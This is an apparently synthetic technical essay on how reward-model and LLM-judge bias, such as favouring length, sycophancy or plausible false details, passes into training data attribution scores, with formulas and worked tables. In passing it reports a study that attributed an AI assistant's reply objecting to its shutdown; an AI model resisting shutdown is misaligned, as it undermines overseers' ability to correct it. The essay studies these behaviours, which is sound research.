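# How Evaluator Bias Enters Training Data Attribution

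## Data attribution, reward models and validity

Training data attribution estimates how a model's behavior would change if its developers removed, reweighted or altered a training example. Developers use it to trace faults to their source, find mislabelled or toxic data, and decide what to train on next. Given a training set and a measured behavior, an attribution method assigns each example a number, called its attribution score. When measuring the behavior requires judgment, as with the helpfulness of an answer, the measurement usually comes from a second model, called an evaluator here. The evaluator's errors can affect the attribution scores.

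### The counterfactual and its estimators

Behind an attribution score stands a question about something that did not happen: what would the model do if it had never seen this example? The direct way to answer is to train twice, once on the full training set $D$ and once with the example $z$ left out, and then compare. Write $\theta(D)$ for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $f$ for the target function, the quantity whose change one wants to explain. The leave-one-out score is

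$$A(z) = f(\theta(D)) - f(\theta(D \setminus z))$$

A positive score means that the example raised $f$. Training also involves chance, so a careful comparison averages over several runs on each side.

Which training examples matter most depends on the choice of $f$, even when their effects are computed exactly. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, using a classifier of clothing images simple enough for exact computation. They kept the training procedure and the change to the data fixed and varied only the measured behavior. Ranking examples by their effect on the model's loss (its prediction error on an image) gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on its raw output for that image.

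Leave-one-out needs one retraining per example, which is infeasible for a language model. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that even the less demanding tests, which retrain on random subsets of the data, take hundreds of runs. Researchers therefore use estimators to try to predict the result of retraining from one trained model or a few.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to deep learning. Instead of deleting $z$, one imagines changing its weight in the training loss $L$ by a tiny amount, works out how the best parameters would shift, and then how $f$ would follow. With $n$ training examples this gives

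$$A(z) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

The two gradients, marked $\nabla$, give the directions in parameter space that increase the target function $f$ and the loss on $z$. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Roughly, an example scores high when fitting it better also increases $f$.

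Koh and Liang checked the formula against real retraining. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit, removed each in turn and retrained. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. Large networks are harder because the derivation assumes that training has reached a well-defined minimum of the loss, which it rarely has. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found an approximation to the Hessian that is practical for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They acknowledged that influence functions match the retraining counterfactual poorly in neural networks. They interpret the formula as estimating a more local effect, namely how the model would change if it fitted $z$ better while staying close to its present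 parameters and outputs.

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the training run itself. Each time the training procedure uses $z$, it moves the parameters a small step, and the product of two gradients estimates how far that step moved the target. TracIn adds up these contributions:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z) = -\sum_{t:\,z_t=z} \eta_t\, \nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

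$\eta_t$ is the size of step $t$. The original version of TracIn measures influence on the loss for a test example, which amounts to setting $f$ to minus that loss. In practice, TracIn evaluates the gradients only at a few saved checkpoints. TracIn and leave-one-out can give different results when the data contain near-copies. If one of ten nearly identical dialogues is removed, the retrained model may behave just as before because nine remain, but TracIn still assigns each of the ten its share of the change during training.

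*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the network as if it were linear near its trained parameters and compresses each example's gradient with a random projection. It then applies a known leave-one-out approximation for logistic regression, averages over several models trained on random subsets, and shrinks the scores, setting small ones to zero. The paper also proposed the linear datamodeling score, a test that works for any estimator. To compute it, researchers train models on random subsets of the data, predict each model's output by summing the attribution scores of the examples in its subset, and calculate the rank correlation between predicted and real outputs. On image classifiers and a small language model, TRAK did about as well as the best method based on mass retraining, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. The other common kind of test, as *Elucidating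 the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes it, checks whether an estimator ranks known supporting examples at the top.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, combined retraining with a test of that second kind. They trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that carried a certain grammatical construction or fact, confirmed that the full model had learned it from those sentences, and then examined the training examples that influence functions ranked highest. On average these examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. They warn that a high score can come from some other feature that the training example shares with the query. A high score also does not guarantee a large effect when someone acts on it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded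 only weakly to the results of reweighting or filtering a language model's data. Estimators therefore introduce a fair amount of error even before an evaluator is involved.

### Why open-ended behavior needs an evaluator

Every formula above needs a target function that can be computed from the model. For a factual answer, this can be the log probability the model assigns to that answer, such as "Warsaw" after the prompt "The capital of Poland is". This quantity has a gradient, and nobody has to judge the model's output to compute it.

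Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, takes too many forms for any single reply to represent it. They also argue that attribution to a single fixed reply tends to return training data with similar wording. This second problem may be smaller in larger models. Grosse and colleagues attributed a reply in which an AI assistant objects to a shutdown. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts had little in common with the reply beyond phrases such as "continue existing", while for a 52-billion-parameter model they shared its themes of survival and farewell. The first problem remains at any size, because the score still covers only one reply.

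The usual remedy is to let the model respond freely and have a separate evaluator grade the responses. For example, *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) deals with questions whose good answers differ in phrasing and structure. The researchers had a language model grade each answer from 0 to 5 by how much of an expert's reference answer it covered. Before relying on these grades, they compared them with an expert's on 100 separate responses. The evaluator's average score over a model's responses can then serve as the target function. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of target in reinforcement learning: the log-probability of a given action, and a stand-in for expected total reward.

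### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model is a language model with a new last layer, which turns the network's internal state at the end of a response into a single number, $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. Its training data are comparisons: two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The labels come from human annotators, from a prompted language model, or from both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the labels to the numbers:

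$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize $-\log P$ over all the labelled pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

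The formula uses only the difference between two responses' rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference, so a reward of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Developers train the reward model on pairs of responses but then use it to score single responses, as *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) notes. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) calls its reward model's score a proxy for quality.

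The formula also reduces all the annotators' reasons for a preference to one number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the limits of Bradley–Terry training, giving the example of a response that is safe but unhelpful. The labels record which response annotators preferred, but not why. Suppose the preferred responses are mostly more accurate and also mostly longer. A reward model can then lower its training loss by tracking accuracy, length or some mixture, and the loss alone does not show which. Later training may then optimize for whatever the reward model tracks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), for example, introduced the InstructGPT models, which were made by fine-tuning GPT-3 to maximize the output of a reward model of this kind.

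An LLM judge is a language model with written grading criteria in its prompt. It needs no preference training of its own, and it returns its grade or verdict as text, sometimes with reasons. Changing a judge's criteria means editing the prompt, while changing a reward model requires new comparisons and another round of training. *JudgeBench* (2024) contrasts judges that compare two responses side by side, as many do, with reward models, which score each response separately. Other judges grade one response at a time, like the judge in the programming course.

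The case for using LLMs as judges rests largely on their agreement with people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. That is a good result for ranking chatbots, but for attribution it leaves open whether the remaining disagreements are random or lean in one direction.

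### Reliability and validity

Educational testing has long distinguished random error from systematic error, and Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, apply this distinction to the grading of machine-written text. When candidates write an essay for a language exam, the examiners want to know how well each one commands the language (the true score), but they only have a mark (the observed score). Some of the gap is random error, from causes such as a tired marker, a bad morning or a lucky choice of question, and it cancels out over many exams. But if the essay is about cricket and the marking scheme gives credit for knowing the rules, fluent candidates who don't know them will lose marks every time. This is systematic error, and hiring more markers to apply the same scheme will not remove it.

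Reliability is the degree to which scores are free of random error. Validity is the degree to which they support the interpretation that people put on them, and systematic error undermines it. One can write the observed score as

$$X = T + B + E$$

where $T$ is the true score, $B$ the systematic error and $E$ the random error. In an evaluator of language models, $T$ belongs to the trait, the property that its users want to measure, and $B$ is the evaluator's bias.

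Repeating a measurement reveals $E$ but not $B$. A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, but this repeatability is not evidence that the score is valid. The same is true of LLM judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose grades were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Finding bias requires a different instrument, such as human raters or another evaluator, to check whether the scores agree and differ where they should. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is based on this idea.

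### What a high attribution score can mean

Suppose a developer wants to know which training data made a chat model helpful and uses a reward model's average score as the target function. In one dialogue that ranks near the top, the assistant solves a user's tax problem in a long, warm reply with a neat list of steps.

The trait may have changed. In that case, the model solves more of its users' problems after training on the dialogue, and the reward model's scores reflect the improvement.

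Perhaps the replies only became longer and warmer, and the reward model scores such replies higher. The model's behavior did change in this case, and retraining without the dialogue would lower the average reward, as the attribution score predicted. But a developer who collected similar dialogues to make the model more helpful would instead make it wordier.

The replies may also have hardly changed. The estimator's approximation may have assigned a large attribution score to an example whose removal makes no difference, or a judge's grades may have varied between batches of replies. Retraining several times and grading more replies would expose such an error, but it would not show whether the replies had become more helpful or only longer, because the same evaluator would still be grading them before and after. Kowal and colleagues, for example, retrain models on filtered data and then have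 an LLM judge rate how evil or sycophantic the models are, so the retrained model's trait score is still a judge's rating.

An example can be at the top of such a ranking because the trait changed, because another feature that the evaluator rewards changed, or because the score changed when neither did.

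## How an evaluator's score becomes an attribution score

When the target function is an evaluator's average score, the model answers each prompt in a set several times, and the evaluator scores every answer. The developer then computes the gradient of the average score and takes its inner product with each example's training gradient.

The evaluator does nothing except the grading, so the way its bias reaches the attribution scores depends on how the grades become a gradient.

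### Why sampled text needs a policy gradient

Once the model has written a response, the response is a fixed string of tokens. The evaluator's score for that string does not depend on the model's parameters, so differentiating an average of recorded scores gives zero. What a small change to the parameters does alter is the probability that the model writes each response. The quantity to differentiate is therefore the expected score,

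$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(x,y)$ is the evaluator's score. Nobody can sum over all possible responses. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this turns the sum back into an average over samples:

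$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

This is the REINFORCE identity, published by Williams in 1992. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a policy and the right-hand side a policy gradient. *INFUSER* (2026) uses the identity to explain why an influence score can serve as the reward for a model that writes training questions.

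The developer can now estimate the gradient of the expected score from samples by multiplying the gradient of each response's log-probability by the response's score and averaging the results. Kowal and colleagues require the measured behavior to be a differentiable function of the model's parameters. The expected score meets this condition even if the evaluator is not differentiable, because the evaluator only has to supply a number. The evaluator can therefore be a reward model or an LLM judge that writes its grade as text.

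The inner product with a training gradient has a simple reading. Let

$$s_z(x,y) = -\eta\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

be the amount by which one training step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ raises the log-probability of response $y$, to a first approximation. The attribution score for that step, written $I_R(z)$ because the target is the expected value of $R$, is

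$$I_R(z) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\, s_z(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_y(R, s_z)\big]$$

The second equality holds because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add up to one. A training step can make some responses more likely only by making others less likely, so $s_z$ averages to zero. TracIn sums these terms over training steps, and influence functions include the inverse Hessian in $s_z$. In each case, an example scores high if it raises the probability of responses that the evaluator rates above the average for their prompt.

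Suppose the model gives one of two replies to a prompt, each half the time, and the evaluator scores them 4 and 2. A training step on $z$ raises the log-probability of the higher-scored reply by 0.02 and lowers that of the other by 0.02. The attribution score is $0.5 \times 4 \times 0.02 - 0.5 \times 2 \times 0.02 = 0.02$. The probabilities become about 0.51 and 0.49, so the expected score rises from 3 to 3.02. If the evaluator had scored the replies 14 and 12, the attribution score would still be 0.02.

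Constant offsets therefore cancel, so it does no harm if Bradley–Terry training leaves a reward model's zero point arbitrary for every prompt, or if a judge grades all answers to medical questions leniently. A bias is harmful only if it affects responses to the same prompt differently. With few samples, an offset does add noise, so practitioners usually subtract a baseline, such as the average score for the prompt, before multiplying.

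### A toxicity detector as the target

Hu and colleagues built a target of this kind for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that alternates between collecting a model's outputs and updating the model on them. Each round's outputs change the model that produces the next round's outputs, so there is no fixed training set to attribute anything to. They therefore limit attribution to one round and ask how much each record collected in that round contributed to that round's update.

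They treat the expected return, meaning the total reward, as the ideal target, but give two reasons for not using it directly. The data on which one would evaluate the model change along with the model, and raw returns vary so much that the influence estimates become noisy. Their substitute is

$$f^{\mathrm{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi^{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \hat{A}^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)\big]$$

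The reference policy $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of the round. The advantage $\hat{A}^{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)$ estimates how much better action $a$ turned out in situation $s$ than that model's average there. The formula therefore holds the samples fixed and subtracts a baseline from their scores. Its gradient equals the policy gradient at the starting parameters when the advantages are accurate. The filtering method computes all its scores at those parameters, which also avoids a pass through training.

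In a language model each token is an action, but a reward model grades only the finished response. PPO for language models also subtracts a penalty at every token for drifting from the original model. For this setting Hu and colleagues devised a sequence-level target,

$$f^{\mathrm{seq}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \pi^{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \hat{A}^{\mathrm{ref}}_{-1}(x,y)\big]$$

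which weights the log-probability of the whole response by the advantage at its last token, where the reward model's score arrives.

They tried it on GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to make its text less toxic. The set-up follows Hugging Face's recipe *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*. The prompts were the first 10 to 15 tokens of texts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings with toxicity ratings. The model continued each prompt for 30 tokens, and a hate speech classifier graded the continuation. The reward was the classifier's raw output, or logit, for the label "neutral".

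Using a raw logit as the score already affects what attribution measures. Hugging Face also tried the probability of "neutral" and the logarithm of the toxicity score, but chose the logit because training converged more smoothly. Logits behave roughly like log odds, and on that scale the step from 99% to 99.99% neutral is about as large as the step from 50% to 99%. A record can therefore get a high attribution score for making harmless text look slightly more harmless to the evaluator, though a reader would notice no improvement.

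In each of 109 rounds, the model wrote 256 continuations, and Hu and colleagues dropped the roughly half that had negative attribution scores. This cut the optimization time per round from 86 seconds to 40, while computing the scores took about 2 seconds. Training with the filter also needed fewer than half as many rounds to surpass ordinary PPO, which reduced the total running time to roughly a quarter. When $f^{\mathrm{return}}$ replaced $f^{\mathrm{seq}}$ as the target, with the same classifier supplying the reward, filtering sped up the early rounds, but training then leveled off where ordinary PPO did.

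Hu and colleagues had already shown that filtering works in games and simulated control tasks, where it took 20 to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO. The reward in those tasks is the outcome the researchers care about, such as reaching the goal on a frozen lake without falling into a hole. The most harmful records in the frozen lake game often had advantages with the wrong sign, so that a good move counted as worse than average. Hu and colleagues argue that such errors do little damage to the target because it aggregates over all the records in a round.

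That defense is weaker for a learned evaluator. Suppose the toxicity classifier gives high scores to bland newspaper prose regardless of its content. Averaging over records won't remove this error, because it occurs in every record written in that style. The classifier's scores also enter the inner product twice, through the advantages in the target and in each record's training gradient. A training step on a bland record then makes the model blander, which raises the target, so the filter keeps the record. Filtering can remove errors specific to a few records, but it tends to preserve an error that most of them share.

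### The second detector

The reward can rise faster without toxicity falling, and Hu and colleagues designed a reasonable test for this. They prompted the model with the full text of 400 toxic comments from Wiki-Toxic, a dataset of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and used a different detector to grade what it wrote next. If the gains came from quirks of the training detector, a detector with different quirks should show smaller gains. Filtered training also did better on this test.

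But the second detector was built for Danish, and Hu and colleagues used it to grade English text. They call it da-electra-hatespeech-detection. Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection* describes that model as a classifier that detects whether a Danish text is offensive, built on a Danish language model and trained on social media posts. The link in their paper leads to a different model from the same institute, described in *Danish BERT for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, which has the same purpose. They may have run either one.

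Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, the documentation of a scoring tool, reports two detectors' toxicity scores for a harmless English sentence about a library and a crude English insult. The classifier that Hu and colleagues used for the reward gives them 0.0002 and 0.8564, respectively. The Danish ELECTRA model gives them 0.0176 and 0.0203. Two sentences are weak evidence, but a detector that barely separates this pair is doubtful as a measure of English abuse. A lower average score from it could mean that the continuations became less offensive, or that they contained fewer strings resembling offensive Danish.

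Even when each is used on its own language, the two detectors measure slightly different things. Hugging Face's card for the reward classifier defines hate as abuse aimed at group characteristics such as religion or gender. Alexandra Institute's *Hate Speech Detection* distinguishes offensive text, which contains profanity or insults, from hateful text, which targets a person or group with intent to harm. It lists the Danish ELECTRA model as a detector of offensive text.

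The efficiency finding still holds, since filtering did raise the training detector's score sooner and with fewer resources. But the second detector adds little evidence that an English reader would find the text less toxic. Grading the continuations again with an English detector, or asking people to read a few hundred of them, would be an easy way to check.

### Preference losses and the reward model's own labels

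A developer can avoid scores for single responses by making the target a preference loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and its loss for one comparison is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

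Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses, $\pi^{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before DPO, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss contains only the probabilities of existing texts, so it can be differentiated directly, without sampling. Any bias in the target comes from the choice of pairs and their labels.

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used such losses to study why training on general human preferences had made models agree with stereotypes more often and answer factual questions less accurately. For each benchmark prompt, they paired the model's outputs from before and after a training stage. They interpreted a high contribution score to mean that a training comparison pushed the model in the direction of the observed change. No evaluator has to grade these pairs, but the loss responds to any differences in tone and length as well as in,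 say, agreement with a stereotype.

For models trained with PPO, Li and colleagues concluded that they could not attribute behavior directly on the language model, so they computed influence on the reward model instead, using the Bradley–Terry loss on the same before-and-after pairs. The result estimates how a human comparison affects the reward model's preference between old and new outputs. This is only indirect evidence about the language model's behavior, and their reward model ranked only 69% of held-out pairs correctly. Hu and colleagues' sequence-level target applies to the language model itself, but it scores the model's own outputs within one round, not the human comparisons used to train the reward model.

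*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) kept PPO's records and gradients but changed the target to the model's loss on worked solutions that people preferred. Filtering by the resulting attribution scores beat ordinary PPO in most of the paper's comparisons on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. The target no longer includes the reward model, though the reward model still sets the advantages in each record's training gradient. But the target covers only the solutions in the validation set, with their particular wording.

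Attribution can also help show how a reward model acquired its bias. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) made two biased versions of a set of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses in one version, and 4.17% to favor more sycophantic responses in the other. They then trained a reward model on each version and ranked the training comparisons by their influence on the model's loss on a small validation set without that bias. For length, the validation set contained comparisons in which the preferred response was both helpful and short.

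A flipped comparison ranked as more harmful than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, where guessing would give 50%. Min and colleagues also ranked the comparisons with their original labels, using the validation set of short responses. Human annotators judged 47 of the 100 most harmful comparisons to be mislabeled, compared with 13 of 100 picked at random.

Here the validation labels serve as the evaluator, and the results depend heavily on them. When Min and colleagues took the validation comparisons from a different dataset, detection fell to 62%. The sycophancy experiment also relies on LLM judges, whose ratings determined which labels to flip. A developer who traces a reward model's bias to its labels still does not know how much that bias distorts the ranking of a chat model's training dialogues.

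### How the error passes through

To work that out, suppose the evaluator's score for a response is

$$R = T + bQ + \varepsilon$$

This is the earlier split into true score, systematic error and random error, with the systematic error written as $bQ$. $Q$ is a feature irrelevant to the trait, such as length beyond what the answer needs, and $b$ is the change in the score per unit of $Q$ when $T$ stays the same. $T$ and $Q$ are each measured in standard deviations across responses.

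The target enters the formulas for influence functions and TracIn only through its gradient. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the attribution score splits in the same way as the evaluator's score:

$$I_R(z) = I_T(z) + b\, I_Q(z) + I_\varepsilon(z)$$

$I_T(z)$ is the score that example $z$ would receive under a perfect measure of the trait, and $I_Q(z)$ is its score for changing the irrelevant feature. The covariance formula gives the same result, because the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances.

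Exact leave-one-out scores split this way too, since they are differences between two average evaluator scores. A better estimator, or full retraining for every example, therefore brings the result closer to $I_R$ but does not change the gap between $I_R$ and $I_T$. The split also doesn't depend on the bias having the form $bQ$, because we can define any evaluator's bias as what remains of the score after subtracting the trait and the random error, and that remainder has its own attribution score.

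For example, a model might be trained on three dialogues. Training on dialogue A makes the model better at solving users' problems and doesn't change the length of its replies. Training on dialogue B makes it slightly better at solving problems and makes its replies much longer. Training on dialogue C has some of both effects.

| Dialogue | Effect on the trait, $I_T$ | Effect on length, $I_Q$ | Score if $b = 0.5$ | Score if $b = -0.1$ |
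|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.01 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.055 |

With $b = 0.5$, dialogue B ranks first, although it contributed the least to helpfulness. Length accounts for 0.15 of its 0.17 score.

An evaluator with a slight bias against length, $b = -0.1$, ranks B last. That rank is correct, but B's score is negative even though B helps, so a filter that drops every example with a negative score would remove it.

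A modest bias can change the order. B overtakes C once $b$ exceeds 0.16 and overtakes A once $b$ exceeds about 0.27. Using two reward models that differ modestly in how they treat length could therefore produce different lists of the best training data for the same model, even if both lists are computed correctly.

### Valid for responses, less valid for training data

Developers usually check an evaluator by its agreement with people on individual responses. That check can go well and still say little about attribution. Suppose $T$ and $Q$ are uncorrelated across responses and vary equally, and ignore the random error. The correlation between the evaluator's score and the trait is then

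$$\mathrm{corr}(R,T) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

For $b = 0.5$ this is 0.89, and 80% of the variance in the evaluator's scores comes from the trait. Most people would call such an evaluator good.

Across training examples, what counts is how much the examples differ in their effects. Write $\sigma_T$ for the standard deviation of $I_T$ over the training set and $\sigma_Q$ for that of $I_Q$. If the two kinds of effect are uncorrelated,

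$$\mathrm{corr}(I_R, I_T) = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + b^2\sigma_Q^2}}$$

Suppose the dialogues differ more in how they change the length of replies ($\sigma_Q = 0.10$) than in how they change helpfulness ($\sigma_T = 0.04$). The correlation is then $0.04/\sqrt{0.0016 + 0.0025}$, or 0.62, so only 39% of the variance in the attribution scores comes from the trait. The same evaluator still correlates 0.89 with the trait on individual responses.

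The discrepancy can also go the other way. If the two standard deviations are swapped, so that the dialogues differ mainly in how helpful they are, the correlation rises to 0.98. An evaluator's validity for attribution therefore depends on how the training examples differ. It may be adequate for sorting textbook solutions written in one house style but poor for sorting dialogues from many sources that differ mostly in manner. Determining which case applies requires estimating both $I_Q$ and $I_R$, and agreement rates on responses cannot provide those estimates.

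### Where the assumptions fail

The figure of 0.62 assumes that the effects are uncorrelated, and in real data they often will not be. For example, dialogues that teach a model to explain its steps may make its answers both better and longer. With a correlation of 0.5 between $I_T$ and $I_Q$, the attribution scores correlate 0.83 with the true ones. With a correlation of −0.5, as when the longest training dialogues are mostly padding, the figure drops to 0.33. Also, if somewhat longer answers serve users better, part of the effect of length belongs to the trait, and someone has to decide how much of the extra length is helpful detail rather than padding.

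Linearity holds for the expected score but fails for many other summaries. For their toxicity benchmark, Li and colleagues sampled five continuations of each prompt and took the highest toxicity score among them. The maximum of a sum does not generally equal the sum of the maxima, so an attribution score for that target does not separate into a trait part and a bias part. Hugging Face's toxicity tool can report the share of texts that score above 0.5. With this cut-off, even constant offsets no longer cancel, because an evaluator that scores every text too high by the same amount pushes more texts above 0.5.

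Rescaling the scores can do more damage. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method related to PPO, compares several sampled responses to each prompt. It divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group (Nautiyal, 2026, *Which Rollout Taught It That?*). If all the responses to a prompt are equally helpful and differ only in length, this division makes the advantages equally large however small $b$ is, as long as it isn't zero. If the target uses these advantages, a weak bias affects it as much as a strong one on such prompts.

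Some estimators are not linear in the target. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes LESS, a method for choosing instruction-tuning data, which replaces the inner product with a cosine so that long answers do not dominate because of their gradient size. At a single checkpoint, dividing by the size of the target's gradient does not change the ranking, because that size is the same for every example. Over several checkpoints, the cosine weights each checkpoint by a factor that depends on the evaluator, so the scores no longer split exactly.

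Linearity in the target does not imply additivity over examples. Even with a perfect evaluator, the effect of removing a hundred examples need not equal the sum of their individual effects. Hu and colleagues suspect this is why, in the games they studied, removing every record with a negative score often did worse than removing only a fraction of them. The best fraction ranged from half in simple tasks to about 6% in the hardest one.

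They also concede that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, because removing a record would have changed which records the model produced later. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* defines a counterfactual by holding the collected records fixed and retraining without one of them, and reports a strong correlation between estimated and actual effects. That comparison leaves out the record's effect on later data collection.

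The random error is perhaps the hardest term to eliminate in practice, though it is the easiest to drop from the algebra. If it adds a standard deviation of 0.04 to the attribution scores, as much as the trait contributes, the correlation falls from 0.62 to 0.53. Sampling more responses reduces the part of the error that comes from the evaluator's grades, but not the part that comes from errors in the estimator's approximation.

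Nautiyal's experiment had no learned evaluator, so it gives an idea of how large the errors from sampling and estimation can be. Nautiyal trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the nonsense token "QZXBT", giving extra reward to some of the early responses that contained the token. A simple text search is enough to check whether a response shows this behavior. Nautiyal then tested whether gradient methods could find the responses that had earned the extra reward.

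At the level of whole training steps, the targeted methods seemed to succeed, picking out rewarded responses at more than four times the rate of chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, without any target, did about as well, and it matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. Gradient size mostly reflected which steps had trained the model at all. In the derivation, a large gradient inflates an example's effect on every target, relevant or not.

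For individual responses, Nautiyal measured how often a gradient method ranked a response with the token above one without it. Fluency, measured as the average log-probability of a response's tokens, predicted the token's presence at least as well as any of the gradient methods. An irrelevant feature can thus enter the attribution score through the estimator as well as the evaluator. After Nautiyal adjusted for fluency, success rates on five batches of fresh responses from the three trained models ranged from 45% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two batches from the same model had rates of 62% and 53%, a large enough difference to turn a positive finding into a null one.

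## What reward models reward besides the intended trait

A bias distorts a ranking of training data only if the evaluator's reward for an irrelevant feature ($b$) and the spread in how much training examples shift that feature ($\sigma_Q$) are both large enough. Researchers have measured $b$ for many features, usually by rewriting a response to change one feature and scoring both versions, but they have measured $\sigma_Q$ much less often.

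Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose features that Skywork-Llama-8B, then the top-ranked reward model on a leading benchmark, might overvalue. Other models rewrote responses to add each feature, and the researchers kept the features that raised the reward even though an LLM judge preferred the version without them. On questions about politics, putting three spaces between words raised the reward. Hardly any fine-tuning data contain triple spaces, so this defect won't affect which examples rank highest. On questions about made-up events, adding plausible false details raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, and a model could well learn that habit from its training data.

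When a response either has or lacks a feature, how easily training changes the share of responses with that feature depends roughly on how common it already is. If a share $p$ of the model's responses has the feature and a training step raises its log odds by a small amount $\delta$, the share rises by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives how far optimizing a reward shifts a behavior, and the same factor $p(1-p)$ appears there. The share rises by about $0.25\,\delta$ for a feature found in half of the responses, and by about $0.01\,\delta$ for one found in 1% of them. Gradient-based attribution therefore gives little weight to a feature that the model almost never shows, although a large fine-tuning set could still introduce it.

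### Length

Length bias has been studied the longest. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) cites studies from 2023 onwards in which reward models relied too much on length and the chat models trained with them became wordy. In some of these studies, replacing the reward model with a simple measure of surface features reduced performance only slightly.

Newer reward models behave differently. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four recent models and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model from 2023. They used grade-school math problems, where an answer can be padded without becoming less correct. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). Fein and colleagues counted how often each reward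 model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. They also correlated reward with length across all responses in RewardBench 2, a general benchmark.

| Reward model | Correct answer wins, unpadded | Correct answer wins, padded | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
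| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

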